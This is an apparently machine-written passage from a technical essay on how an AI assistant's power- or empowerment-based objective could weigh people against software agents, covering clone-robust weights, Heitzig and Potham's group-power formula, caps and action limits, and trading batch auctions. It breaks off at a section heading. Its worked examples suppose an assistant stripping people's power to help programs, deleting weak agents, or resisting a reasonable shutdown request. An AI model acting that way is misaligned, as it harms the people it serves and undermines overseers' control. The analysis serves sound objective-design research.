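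Other research deals with duplicate options rather than duplicate voters. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of an existing candidate doesn't change the outcome. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) apply this idea to training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. They show that near-duplicate answers can distort the standard method, and correct this by giving less weight to answers that resemble others. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) adds that whole AI models are easy to copy and adjust, which creates sets of clones when models are the candidates.

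The closest match to weighting software agents is Berriaud (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, who studies how to weight any collection of items when someone may have added duplicates on purpose. Similar items share weight, and a small change in an item should cause only a small change in the weights. A simple rule in this spirit would give agent $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j k_{ij}},$$

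where $k_{ij}$ is 1 for identical agents and 0 for unrelated ones, and the sum includes the agent itself. A hundred identical copies then have a total weight of 1. If their owner modifies them until each pair has a similarity of 0.5, the total rises to about 2, and if they become completely unrelated it rises to 100.

Forks are harder to handle than exact copies. *Independence of Approximate Clones (2026)* proves that if a voting rule follows the majority when there are two candidates, removing one of two near-clones can change its outcome, however small the permitted difference between the clones. Procaccia and colleagues' method provides a weaker guarantee, that a near-duplicate has at most a small effect.

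The designer must also decide what makes two agents similar. If similarity means having the same code, two copies of a program share one agent's weight even when they help different patients, each of whom depends on their own copy. If similarity means affecting the same things, an owner can raise the copies' total weight by giving each one a slightly different job.

### Counting by agent, owner or group

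Instead of measuring similarity, the designer could average the normalized scores of all the programs that belong to one owner, so that each owner's software gets one vote. Or the designer could average over the whole group of people and the whole group of programs:

$$W = \frac{1}{N_H}\sum_{i \in \text{people}} \frac{\mathcal{E}_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{j \in \text{software}} \frac{\mathcal{E}_j}{M_j},$$

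where $N_H$ is the number of people and $N_S$ the number of programs. The two averages could also serve as inputs to a rule that puts people first, but here the assistant simply adds them.

Suppose there are 1,000 people and ten owners, who at first run 10 programs each and later run 1,000 each.

| Who gets one vote | Software's share of total weight: 100 programs | Software's share: 10,000 programs | One program's weight, if a person's is 1: 100 programs | One program's weight: 10,000 programs |
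|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent | 9% | 91% | 1 | 1 |
| Each owner's software | 1% | 1% | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Each group | 50% | 50% | 10 | 0.1 |

Counting by owner removes the advantage of making copies, as long as the assistant can identify each program's owner. An owner could still register ten companies and divide the programs among them. Checking every owner would be expensive, but Conitzer's *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* shows when it is enough to check only certain sets of reports and discard some of those found to come from the same source.

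Counting by owner also gives software owners a second vote on top of their own. The designer could prevent this by scoring each owner and their programs as a single agent. But if an owner could personally attain 20 bits and their program could attain 2,000, the denominator of their joint score would be up to 2,020. A gain of 2 bits in the owner's own life would then count for about 0.001 instead of 0.10, so the assistant would have little reason to protect the owner's personal freedom.

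Group normalization caps software's total weight at half, but it can leave each person with very little weight. The fewer programs there are, the more each one counts. With 1,000 people and 100 programs, raising one person from 10 to 12 bits adds 0.0001 to the total, and raising one program from 1,000 to 1,100 bits adds 0.0005. The program's gain now counts for more than the person's, which it didn't when each agent had one vote.

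The designer could correct this by adding up people's scores and averaging only the software's. Each person would then have a weight of 1, and all software together would count as much as one person. That may be too little if some programs have moral claims of their own, and normalization doesn't determine the right weight for software.

The assistant may also be able to change the group's average by changing how many people are counted as members. If nine people score 0.8 and a tenth scores 0.1, the average is 0.73. An assistant that stopped recognizing the tenth person as a member would raise the average to 0.8, so the designer has to fix the list of people as well as each person's maximum.

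## Giving less weight to agents that are already powerful

Normalization changes how much each agent's bits count, but an agent's thousandth bit still counts as much as its first. A designer can instead give each extra bit less weight the more bits an agent already has. Economists often treat income this way because they assume an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Heitzig and Potham's objective treats people's power the same way. If their formula also counted software, it would stop a few fast or capable programs from dominating the score, but large numbers of weak programs could still dominate it.

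### Power as the number of attainable goals

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham proposed measuring a person's power by how many different goals the person could attain. In 2026 they revised the measure and derived much of it from axioms, which are conditions they think such a measure should meet. A goal is any set of states of the world that the person might want. The assistant uses a model of human behavior to estimate how likely the person would be to attain each possible goal if they wanted to, without trying to guess which goal they have.

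If the world is in state $s$, the person's capability to attain goal $g$ is

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g, \\ \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If everything ends without the person attaining the goal, $C_g$ is 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps has a capability of about 0.90. The person's individual power combines all the goals:

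$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

Someone who can bring about any one of eight goals with certainty scores $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, the same as their empowerment. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1 so that reliable control counts for more than unreliable control. Heitzig and Potham consider 2 a natural value, which makes a choice between two certain outcomes worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, is worth 0 bits because $4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$.

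Individual power also depends on how accurately a person chooses, which channel capacity does not measure. Suppose every item on a menu leads to a different goal, and a person is 20 times as likely to pick the item they want as any other given item. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, this person has the most power, 2.4 bits, with a menu of 19 items. With 100 items they have only 1.5 bits, because they pick the wrong item more often. A program that is 1,000 times as likely to pick the right item as any other given item has the most power, 8 bits, with 999 items. The formula therefore assigns more power to agents that choose accurately, as many programs would.

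No capability can exceed 1, which rules out utility monsters for any single goal, but individual power still grows with the number of goals. A program that controls 1,000 independent switches can attain any of $2^{1000}$ combinations with certainty, so it has 1,000 bits of power. One of the axioms requires this, because power over independent parts of the world must add up. A plain sum of individual power would therefore favor software for the same reasons as a plain sum of empowerment. Any protection for people has to come from how the objective combines individual scores.

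### How the axioms lead to the group score

Heitzig and Potham define the power of a group as

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $I_h$ is the individual power of person $h$, and $\xi$ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the score favors the least powerful. Each person adds a shortfall of $2^{-\xi I_h}$ to the sum, and the group score rises when the total shortfall falls. With $\xi = 1$, the shortfall is 1 for someone with 0 bits, 1/2 for someone with 1 bit and 1/8 for someone with 3 bits.

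Several axioms behind this formula are standard in welfare economics. The score depends only on how much power people have, not on who has it. It rises whenever anyone's power rises. When the assistant compares two situations, people with the same power in both don't affect the comparison. These conditions imply that the score is a sum of some function of each person's power, or a transformation of that sum.

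A less familiar axiom requires that, as a new member's power grows without limit, the group's score approaches what it was before they joined. The function must therefore approach zero for very powerful people. A plain sum of bits fails this condition because the total would also grow without limit.

Heitzig and Potham's next axiom is that the ranking of any two situations should not change if every goal takes longer to attain, so that all capabilities shrink by the same factor. Everyone then loses the same number of bits. Only three kinds of function satisfy this axiom: a straight line, a rising exponential, and a negative exponential that levels off, such as $-2^{-\xi I}$.

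Either of two further axioms rules out all but the last. The first, the Pigou–Dalton principle, requires that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raise the score, as long as the transfer doesn't reverse their order. The other requires that some losses to one person be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up. The logarithm outside the sum comes from a separate axiom about adding up one person's power over independent parts of the world. The logarithm doesn't affect how the score ranks situations at a single moment.

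### What the formula does with strong programs

Heitzig and Potham's objective counts only the power of humans. Extending it to software means accepting their axioms for programs too, including the axiom that it doesn't matter who has the power. A program and a person with 1 bit of power each would then have an equal claim to the AI's help.

No published experiment shows how the formula would settle conflicts between group members. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small grid with one person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The group had only one person, so the robot never had to weigh one member's power against another's.

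The earlier example of dividing 1,000 units of a resource between a person and some software illustrates what might happen. The table shows the person's share if the assistant maximizes the plain sum or the group score, with each agent's bits as its individual power.

| Software | Plain sum | Group score, $\xi = 1$ | Group score, $\xi = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program that already has a million units | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
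| One program that adds 2 bits to a lasting record with each unit | 0 | 990 | 995 |
| 100 agents that all benefit from each unit | 8.9 | 90 | 445 |
| 100 agents that split the software's units | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

Under the group score with $\xi = 1$, the program with the lasting record gets about 10 units instead of all 1,000. At that point it has 20 bits and a shortfall of about one millionth, so the assistant has almost nothing to gain by giving it more. The person also does better against 100 agents that share the benefit of each unit. But if the agents must split the units, the person gets only an equal share, whatever $\xi$ is.

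Maximizing the group score doesn't always spread resources out. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, two people share one unit of a resource, and $m$ units give a person $m^2$ bits. With $\xi = 1$, an even split gives each person a quarter of a bit and leaves a total shortfall of 1.68. Giving everything to one person lowers the total to 1.5, so the assistant prefers to do that. With $\xi = 4$, it would prefer the even split. Software could also have increasing returns, since a program with half the memory it needs may not run.

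### A thousand new programs

Suppose a group consists of ten people with 3 bits each and one program with 1,000 bits, and $\xi = 1$. The people's total shortfall is $10/8 = 1.25$. The program's shortfall is $2^{-1000}$, which has about 300 zeros after the decimal point. If the program lost 980 of its bits, the total shortfall would rise by only about 0.000001.

Now someone starts 1,000 new programs that can't yet influence anything. Each has 0 bits and a shortfall of 1, so together they add 1,000 to the total, 800 times as much as the people do. Giving one of them its first bit lowers the total by 0.5, which is eight times the 0.0625 gained by raising a person from 3 bits to 4.

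Giving all ten people unlimited power would lower the total shortfall by 1.25, which is less than giving three of the programs one bit each would. The assistant would even take away all the people's power if this let it give 18 programs one bit each, because the people's loss would add 8.75 to the total shortfall and the programs' gain would subtract 9.

Heitzig and Potham assign 0 bits of power to someone if the same outcome is certain whatever they do. Many ordinary programs could score this low. For example, a payroll script that always pays the same salaries on the same day would do so whatever goal the assistant attributed to it. The objective would therefore put more weight on increasing the script's power than on increasing that of any person with some choice, even though the script has no use for more power.

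In the 2025 version of the measure, individual power can be negative, which makes the problem worse. Heitzig and Potham give an agent −4 bits if 16 outcomes are equally likely and it can't influence which one happens. Its shortfall is then 16 instead of 1. The 2026 version normally avoids this by requiring the list of possible goals to cover every state, including the current one, so everyone always attains at least one goal and individual power can't fall below zero.

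Under this formula, an owner could help a program by misleading the assistant about how powerful it already is, rather than how powerful it might become, as under normalization. If a program has 10 bits of empowerment and its owner reports 0, the assistant would value its next bit 1,024 times as much as it would with an accurate report. An owner could also get more weight for a powerful program by splitting it into many weak ones.

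### Protecting a person's last bit

Heitzig and Potham chose $\xi = 1$ to stop the assistant from taking away someone's last choice between two options. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so their total shortfall is $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person's shortfall alone is 1. The total will then be above 1 however much power the other gains, so the assistant can't improve the score this way.

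A result in the 2026 paper, Corollary 4.1, extends this to larger groups. Heitzig and Potham prove that reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 can't be made up by raising $k$ others from 1 bit each to any level, provided that

$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1.$$

The proof compares total shortfalls. Before the change, the $k+1$ people have a total shortfall of $(k+1)2^{-\xi}$, which is at most 1 under this condition. Afterward, the person who lost out has a shortfall of 1 and everyone else still has a small one, so the total is more than 1. With $\xi = 1$, the last bit is safe against gains to one other person, and with $\xi = 3$ it is safe against gains to seven. Protecting it against gains to a million others requires $\xi$ to be about 20, since $2^{20} - 1$ is 1,048,575.

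People with more than one bit have less protection. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, study the same kind of formula with incomes in place of bits. They start with two people who have equal incomes and ask how much one could lose if the other's gains had no limit. Translated into bits, their answer is $1/\xi$. The same calculation with $k$ others gives a maximum loss of

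$$\frac{\log_2(k+1)}{\xi} \text{ bits.}$$

If a million others are at the same level, a person could lose almost 20 bits with $\xi = 1$ and almost one bit with $\xi = 20$.

Anyone who starts below the maximum loss can lose everything. With $\xi = 1$ and two people at half a bit each, the assistant would reduce one to 0 if this raised the other to 1.3 bits. Fleurbaey and Zambrano consider this lack of protection at low levels a serious disadvantage of the formula, although a higher $\xi$ makes the unprotected range very small.

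A $\xi$ of 20 gives far more priority to the worse-off than people seem to want for incomes. Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite surveys that measure aversion to inequality with a standard coefficient, which averaged 2.9 in a sample of students and 3.27 in Ontario. A coefficient of 3 means that, for small transfers, it is worth taking 8 dollars from someone to give 1 dollar to a person half as rich. If the number of attainable goals takes the place of income, the coefficient equals $\xi + 1$, so the surveys would suggest a $\xi$ of about 2, which protects a person's last bit against gains to only three others. With $\xi = 20$, it would be worth removing about 2 million options from one person to give one option to someone with half as many. People may feel differently about options than about money, so the surveys are only a rough guide.

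Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some of their axioms may seem extreme because they imply a strong aversion to inequality. They defend this aversion with the idea that everyone should have certain minimal rights, which others' gains can't override.

### When the weakest agents are programs

Corollary 4.1 covers only gains to others who already have 1 bit. If a program has 0 bits, nothing prevents the assistant from taking a person's last bit to empower the program, whatever the value of $\xi$. Suppose the assistant can move the person from 1 bit to 0 and the program from 0 bits to 1. The score stays the same because it does not depend on who has the power. If the program ends up with even slightly more than 1 bit, the score rises and the assistant makes the change.

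Raising $\xi$ makes the person's position worse when several programs have 0 bits. Suppose the assistant can give each of them a tenth of a bit by taking away the person's last bit. With $\xi = 1$, it would do this only if at least eight programs gained. With $\xi = 20$, two would be enough, because their combined shortfall would fall from 2 to 0.5, while the person's would rise from almost 0 to 1.

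A higher $\xi$ also gives less weight to people with a moderate amount of power. With $\xi = 1$, a program's first bit is worth eight times as much as a person's fourth. With $\xi = 2$ it is worth 64 times as much, and with $\xi = 20$ more than a billion billion times. So raising $\xi$ to protect people from a million programs works only if those programs are at least as powerful as the people.

As $\xi$ grows without limit, a suitably rescaled version of the score depends only on the least powerful agent. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) includes this limit in its definition of the family of formulas that the group score belongs to. If the least powerful agent were a payroll script that always had 0 bits, this limiting score would be 0 regardless of the other agents' power, so the assistant would have no reason to prefer one action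 to another.

With a finite $\xi$, a script whose power never changes doesn't affect choices about a single moment, but it can affect choices that involve several moments. Heitzig and Potham raise the total shortfall at each moment to a power $\eta$ before adding up over time, and a large enough $\eta$ discourages the assistant from reducing people's power at one time to increase it at another.

For example, suppose $\eta = 2$, $\xi = 1$ and the assistant doesn't discount the future. It can give each of ten people eight attainable goals in each of two periods, or five goals in one period and 25 in the other. If it counts only the people, it chooses the steady option, because $1.25^2 + 1.25^2$ is less than $2^2 + 0.4^2$. If it also counts 1,000 scripts that always have 0 bits, it adds 1,000 to each number before squaring, and the uneven option has the lower total. Counting the scripts therefore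 removes the people's protection against a temporary loss, even though the scripts gain nothing from the choice.

### Sum or average

A designer might try to reduce the effect of numbers by averaging the shortfalls instead of adding them. Pardeshi and colleagues use a version of the formula in which the members' weights add up to 1. With equal weights for $n$ agents and power in bits, it becomes

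$$\bar{P} = -\frac{1}{\xi}\log_2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 2^{-\xi I_i}\right).$$

This score is easier to interpret. If everyone has 3 bits, the average score is 3, however many agents there are. Under the original formula with $\xi = 1$, one person with 3 bits gives a score of 3, but ten such people give a score of −0.32.

Averaging doesn't help the ten people against 1,000 programs that already exist, because dividing by $n$ doesn't change the ranking of options when they all involve the same agents. A program's first bit still counts eight times as much as a person's fourth.

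The choice between sum and average matters once the number of agents can change. Philosophers and economists have long debated similar questions about human populations. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the subject, explains that utilitarians agree on promoting the total well-being of a fixed population, but that real decisions also affect who comes into existence. Nearly all large policy decisions do so, according to Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears (2022) in *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation*. Heitzig and Potham expect such issues to arise for their objective in very large settings. With software, they could arise in a single office, where one employee can start or delete hundreds of programs in a day.

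The table shows how starting or deleting a program would change the score under four rules, if doing so did not affect anyone else's power. For the average rule, the group also includes people with 3 bits of power.

| Rule | Start a program with 0 bits | Start one with 1,000 bits | Delete one with 0 bits | Delete one with 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up shortfalls of existing agents | Falls | Almost no change | Rises | Almost no change |
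| Average shortfalls of existing agents | Falls | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Add up shortfalls, and keep deleted agents in the sum at 0 bits | Falls | Almost no change | No change | Falls |
| Add up shortfalls, and include every possible program from the start at 0 bits | No change | Rises | No change | Falls |

If the assistant adds up the shortfalls of existing agents, the easiest way to improve the score is to delete weak ones. Deleting the 1,000 new programs would remove 1,000 from the total shortfall, while giving each of them one bit would remove only 500. The rule would also endanger people. Each person with 3 bits adds 1/8 to the total, so the score would improve if that person died and the assistant stopped counting them.

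Averaging the shortfall across agents gives the assistant a reason to create powerful programs. If ten people have 3 bits each, the average score is 3. Suppose the assistant could start 71 programs with 1,000 bits each, but doing so would reduce all ten people to 0 bits. The total shortfall would rise from 1.25 to 10, but it would be divided by 81 agents instead of 10. The average score would rise slightly above 3, so the assistant would start the programs. Using the total shortfall instead would prevent this, because a powerful new agent adds almost nothing to the total and can't offset anyone's loss. Averaging violates the axiom that adding an all-powerful member changes nothing, so it restores some of the influence that the axiom takes away from powerful programs.

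Keeping deleted agents in the sum at 0 bits removes the reward for deletion and protects people, since a person's death then adds to the total shortfall. But it also makes powerful programs hard to shut down. Starting a program with 10 bits adds only 0.001 to the total, so the assistant would do it for a small benefit to one person. Shutting the program down later would add another 0.999. Giving unlimited power to seven people with 3 bits each would not offset that increase, so the assistant might resist a reasonable request to turn the program off.

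If the objective counts every possible program from the beginning, the assistant has a reason to launch as many as it can. With $\xi = 1$, raising a program from 0 to 1 bit of power lowers the total shortfall by 0.5, four times as much as giving unlimited power to a person who already has 3 bits.

The designer could forbid the assistant from starting or deleting any agent that it counts. The assistant could then no longer raise its score directly by changing the population, but owners could still start programs themselves. The assistant would immediately give more weight to helping each new program with 0 bits of empowerment than to helping a person with 3 bits.

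## Capping what is counted and capping what agents can do

A diminishing weight shrinks as an agent gains bits of empowerment but never reaches zero, while a cap sets the weight to zero above a chosen level. If the designer counts at most 20 bits for any program, a program with 2,000 bits adds no more to the shared objective than one with 20.

"Cap" can also mean a limit on what a program can do, such as ten payments a day. This kind of cap, on the action channel, restricts the program whatever the assistant's objective is, whereas a cap on the score changes what the assistant tries to bring about but not what the program can do.

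### Caps on the score

The designer can cap each program at $c$ bits or all software together at $C$ bits. The software term is then one of

$$\sum_j \min(\mathcal{E}_j,\, c) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min\Big(\sum_j \mathcal{E}_j,\; C\Big).$$

Suppose again that the assistant has 1,000 units to divide between a person and some programs, each of which adds 2 bits to a lasting record with every unit. Under the plain sum, the person gets nothing. With a cap of $c = 20$ bits per program, a single program reaches its cap after 10 units. Giving it more would add nothing to the objective, so the assistant gives the other 990 units to the person. But the assistant also gives 10 units to each additional program, so if there are a hundred programs, the person again gets nothing.

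| Number of programs | Person's units: no cap | 20 bits per program | 20 bits for all software | 2,000 bits for all software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 990 | 990 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 500 | 990 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 990 | 0 |

With a cap on the group total, starting more programs no longer takes anything away from the person. But the cap has no effect until the software's total reaches it. If $C = 2{,}000$, software gets all 1,000 units even with only one program.

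A low group cap protects people better, but it leaves less room for useful programs. If the cap is 20 bits and a thousand spam bots already reach it together, a program that reads X-rays for a hospital can add nothing to the software term. The assistant would help that program only if doing so raised people's own scores.

Whether a program exceeds a cap can also depend on the sensor's precision. The price-setting program from earlier is below a 20-bit cap if the sensor records prices to the cent, but above it if the sensor records them to six decimal places.

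### Power above the cap

The main weakness of a score cap is that an agent's power above the cap doesn't affect the assistant's score. Suppose a company's backup program has 20 bits of empowerment, exactly its cap, and the assistant can reorganize the backups in two ways. One leaves the program as it is and gives an employee 5 bits. The other gives the program access to every account in the company, raising it to 2,000 bits, and gives the employee 5.01 bits. The assistant chooses the second because the employee gets 0.01 bits more. It would just as readily cut a program from 2,000 bits to 20 if that gave the employee another 0.01 bits.

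The cap does help if a program's extra power directly reduces someone's score. In the shared office, the plain sum was highest when the heating program acted alone. If the designer counts at most 1 bit for the program and the assistant can turn down the program's strength, the best setting is about 6 instead of 99. The program then has exactly 1 bit, and the person has about 0.1 bits instead of none. More strength would only add noise to the person's channel. But the backup program's extra access doesn't interfere with anyone yet, so it doesn't lower the employee's score.

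### Charging for excess power

The designer could penalize excess power by subtracting $\lambda$ for every bit above the cap. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the penalty for the backup program's 1,980 extra bits is 1.98, so the assistant leaves the program as it is. It would still grant the access if the employee gained more than 1.98 bits.

A charge per bit treats a long log file like access to the payroll. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, use a measure closer to effective power. They train teams of agents by trial and error, and define the power of agent $j$ over agent $i$ as the damage $j$ could do by changing one action:

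$$\text{power}_{j \to i}(s) = V_i(s) - \min_{a_j} V_i(s, a_j).$$

Here $V_i(s)$ is the total reward agent $i$ can expect from state $s$ if everyone acts as usual, and $V_i(s, a_j)$ is what it can expect if $j$ first takes action $a_j$. Each agent maximizes its task reward minus $\lambda$ times the power others have over it.

In a small example, an agent can choose X, which earns 3 but lets its partner reduce that to 0, or Y, which earns 2 whatever the partner does. With the penalty, X is worth $3 - 3\lambda$ and Y is still worth 2, so the agent switches to Y when $\lambda$ exceeds 1/3.

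Li and Dennis prove that the penalized objective is equivalent to an unpenalized one in a game where, with probability $\lambda$, a partner turns hostile for one randomly chosen step. A designer who thinks a program has a 1% chance of going wrong in this way therefore has a reason to set $\lambda = 0.01$.

The penalty has to apply in every state. If it applied only at the start, the agents would plan as though a partner that had failed once could not fail again, and would go back to relying on it.

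Heitzig and Potham suggest a related safeguard against the assistant itself. The assistant would plan as though, at each step, it had a small chance of breaking down or starting to minimize people's power. This should discourage it from making people too dependent on it. The safeguard doesn't cover other programs, but a designer could extend it to them.

Li and Dennis tested the penalty in a version of Overcooked, the cooperative cooking game. Two cooks shared a nearby pot, and each had a private pot farther away. The shared pot was faster, but either cook could ruin the other's soup there by adding the wrong ingredient. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the cooks learned to rely less on the shared pot. Power over one cook fell from 217 to 86, and power over the other fell from 204 to 77, while the team's reward fell from about 105 to 94.

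In a second version, mixing the wrong ingredients caused an explosion that subtracted 100,000 points, and $\lambda$ was 0.0001. The penalty reduced average power over the two cooks from about 140,000 and 242,000 to less than 140 each, and again reduced the reward by about a tenth. Li and Dennis also tried a simpler method, which inserted hostile actions into training at random with probability $\lambda$. It left power at about 297,000 and 78,000, because one hostile action in 10,000 gave the cooks too few examples to learn from. The method that worked calculates the worst action at every step, which requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try another action.

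The measure would need changes before it could restrain fast software, because it covers only one hostile step. For a program that acts 100 times a second, that step lasts a hundredth of a second. Li and Dennis leave longer deviations to future work.

Software can also influence people through messages. Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024), in *The Power in Communication*, extend the penalty to the damage a misleading message could do. They trained three simulated predators to find one prey while constantly exchanging messages. Without the penalty, the predators always succeeded when they were cooperating, succeeded 84% of the time when messages were off, and never succeeded when they were rivals that could still send messages. With the penalty, they succeeded every time in all three settings. Piazza and colleagues warn that the right penalty size depends on the environment and takes tuning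 to find.

### Limiting the actions themselves

An assistant will accept a penalty if it gains enough in return. *Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) imposes a fixed limit instead. It studies systems that choose one of several agents for each task, then become more likely to choose that agent again if its answer was correct. In simulated financial tasks, this feedback alone consistently led the system to choose the same agent every time. The limited version moves the selection probabilities back inside a permitted range after every update, so no agent's probability of being chosen can exceed the limit. The simulations assume a perfect judge of which answers are correct.

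The learning process cannot change the permitted range. Under a shared objective, someone other than the assistant likewise has to control a program's rate limit, because an assistant that maximizes a plain sum of empowerment can otherwise raise its score by lifting the limit.

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, offers a way to calculate what a spending limit does to empowerment. Each action has a cost, and the calculation includes only the sequences whose total cost fits the agent's budget:

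$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \text{cost}(a_t) \le B.$$

For example, a program might have ten steps. At each step it can wait for free or pay $1 to write one of four symbols to a lasting record that also shows the time. Without a limit it can leave $5^{10}$ different records, which gives it 23.2 bits. With a budget of $3 it can leave 8,441, or 13 bits. The budget cuts the maximum number of writes by 70% but the bits by only 44%, because the program can still choose when to write.

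Tsiokos notes that this calculation checks only the starting budget. A trading program that earns money as it goes could do more than the calculation allows for.

Other limits lower the score by very different amounts. A program with 1,000 commands, 100 steps and ten independent sessions, all of which leave lasting records, scores about 9,966 bits. Halving its speed or its number of sessions halves the score, while halving its list of commands lowers it by only 10%. The change in score can also differ from the change in effective power. If one of the 1,000 commands transfers money, removing it lowers the score by about 1.4 bits but may eliminate most of the harm the program could do.

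### Keeping only a few action sequences

A more direct limit restricts how many different plans an agent can choose among. *Empowerment* calls this impoverished empowerment. A 2011 paper by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, included in Anthony's *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (2017), tests the idea. The aim was to make long horizons computable and closer to what an animal could manage.

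The agent could move north, south, east or west on a grid with walls. Six steps give 4,096 possible action sequences, and a limit of 2 bits allows the agent to keep four of them. The algorithm groups sequences that have similar results, then keeps one from each group, favoring the sequences that contribute most to the agent's empowerment.

A moderate limit may not reduce the agent's empowerment. On an open grid, the 4,096 sequences end in only 49 different cells, so the agent has 5.6 bits of empowerment and could drop sequences with duplicate endpoints without losing any. The 2-bit limit is much stricter and leaves only four sequences. In the typical results that Anthony presents, each of the four ended in a cell that no other sequence could reach.

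Random disturbances also affected which sequences the agent kept. In a world with four rooms, it didn't always keep one route into each room. When each move had a 5% chance of going wrong, it favored destinations that were farther apart, so that a single error was less likely to turn one plan into another.

The limit also made longer plans practical. Anthony and colleagues built 15-step sequences in three rounds of five steps, keeping 16 sequences after each round. This required checking 33,792 sequences instead of about a billion. The agent still reached the farthest points in all four directions and more than half of the farthest corners. But some of the sequences ended close together, which wasted part of the agent's limit of 16.

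A limit of 2 bits restricts how many results a program can choose among, but not how drastic each result can be. If the program's four remaining options include deleting a database, the limit hasn't made the program safe. A designer who wants to restrain software needs to control which options remain as well as how many.

### Slowing down trading programs

In financial markets, people have proposed and adopted rules to reduce the advantage of machine speed. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, as they arrive. When news changes the value of a stock, trading programs race to buy or sell at the old price before the trader who offered it can withdraw it.

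Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied these races using messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade. The data cover 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each stock in the FTSE 100. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

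Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then process them together at a single price. In a continuous market, a program that is 10 millionths of a second faster than its rival wins every race. In a batch auction, the head start matters only if news arrives in one window of 10 millionths of a second just before the auction, which happens about once in 10,000 times.

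Some exchanges instead use a speed bump, a short delay for incoming orders. The American exchange IEX delays orders by 350 millionths of a second. An equal delay for everyone doesn't change who arrives first, so a speed bump protects slower traders only if some actions can skip it, such as updating an out-of-date price.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market designs that end the races would reduce the cost of trading, measured by the market's cost of liquidity, by 17%, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Both estimates come from observing races in a continuous market, so the 17% is a prediction rather than a measurement from an exchange that has adopted such a design. In a letter to the US derivatives regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argue that batching would also make brief, sudden crashes less likely, because more orders would be available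 at each price.

Batch auctions would mostly reduce the advantage that fast programs have over other programs. A person takes about two-tenths of a second to react to even a simple signal, so they would still miss the first auction after any news. The auctions also wouldn't limit how many things a program can do at once. A program that chose among ten prices for each of 1,000 stocks in every auction would still produce about 33,000 bits per second, compared with a person's 10. Batch auctions reduce what a trader gains from being first, even if the program's empowerment score stays high.

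### What the limits cost people

A limit on what software can do also limits what the people it works for can do. If a clinic's program may send only ten messages an hour, 500 appointment reminders take 50 hours, and some patients will get theirs too late.

The loss depends on which actions the limit removes. In an earlier example, a person gave one of four errands to an agent that could bring about 1,024 results. If a 2-bit limit leaves the agent those four errands, the person loses no empowerment. If it leaves four other results, the person's empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0. A designer who doesn't know what people will ask for can't be sure the limit will keep the actions they need.

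People disagree about whether slowing trading programs down has a net cost. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, reports that defenders of fast trading say it makes markets more efficient and makes it easier to buy and sell. The estimate by Aquilina and colleagues suggests that the races themselves have the opposite effect. A limit costs investors little if it removes speed that programs use only to beat one another, but more if it slows the programs that keep prices up to date.

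### Splitting one agent into many

An owner can often get around a limit on each agent by starting more agents. If each agent may send 100 requests a minute, ten agents together can send 1,000. If no agent may handle more than half of a system's tasks, two copies of the same program can handle all of them.

Splitting can also lower a penalty on power without reducing the power itself. In their experiments with more than two agents, Li and Dennis averaged the power that the other agents had over each agent. If one program could reduce someone's reward by 100 points, adding 99 harmless programs would lower the average from 100 to 1, though the danger would be the same.

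Piazza and colleagues point out that measuring each agent's power separately can miss what a coalition could do. Suppose ten programs each hold a copy of a company's records. None could destroy all the records alone, so each has no power over the company when measured separately. If all ten run the same faulty code, they could delete every copy on the same day.

Limiting the total use of a shared resource removes much of the incentive to split one agent into many. A server might accept 1,000 software requests a minute in total, however many agents send them. Batch auctions work similarly, because a trader who splits one program into a hundred still has to wait for the same auction. The server's operator doesn't need to know which agents are copies, but does need to tell software from people, since a program could send requests through an employee's account. An agent's owner may also be able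 to use a server without a limit, just as a trader can send orders to an exchange that still trades continuously.

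## Scoring humans and software agents in separate tiers

A designer who can tell software agents from people can put them in different tiers of the objective, score each tier separately, and choose a rule for how the two scores interact. Adding the scores, as in group normalization, still lets a large enough gain for software offset a loss to people, but other rules restrict that exchange.

### Four rules for two tiers

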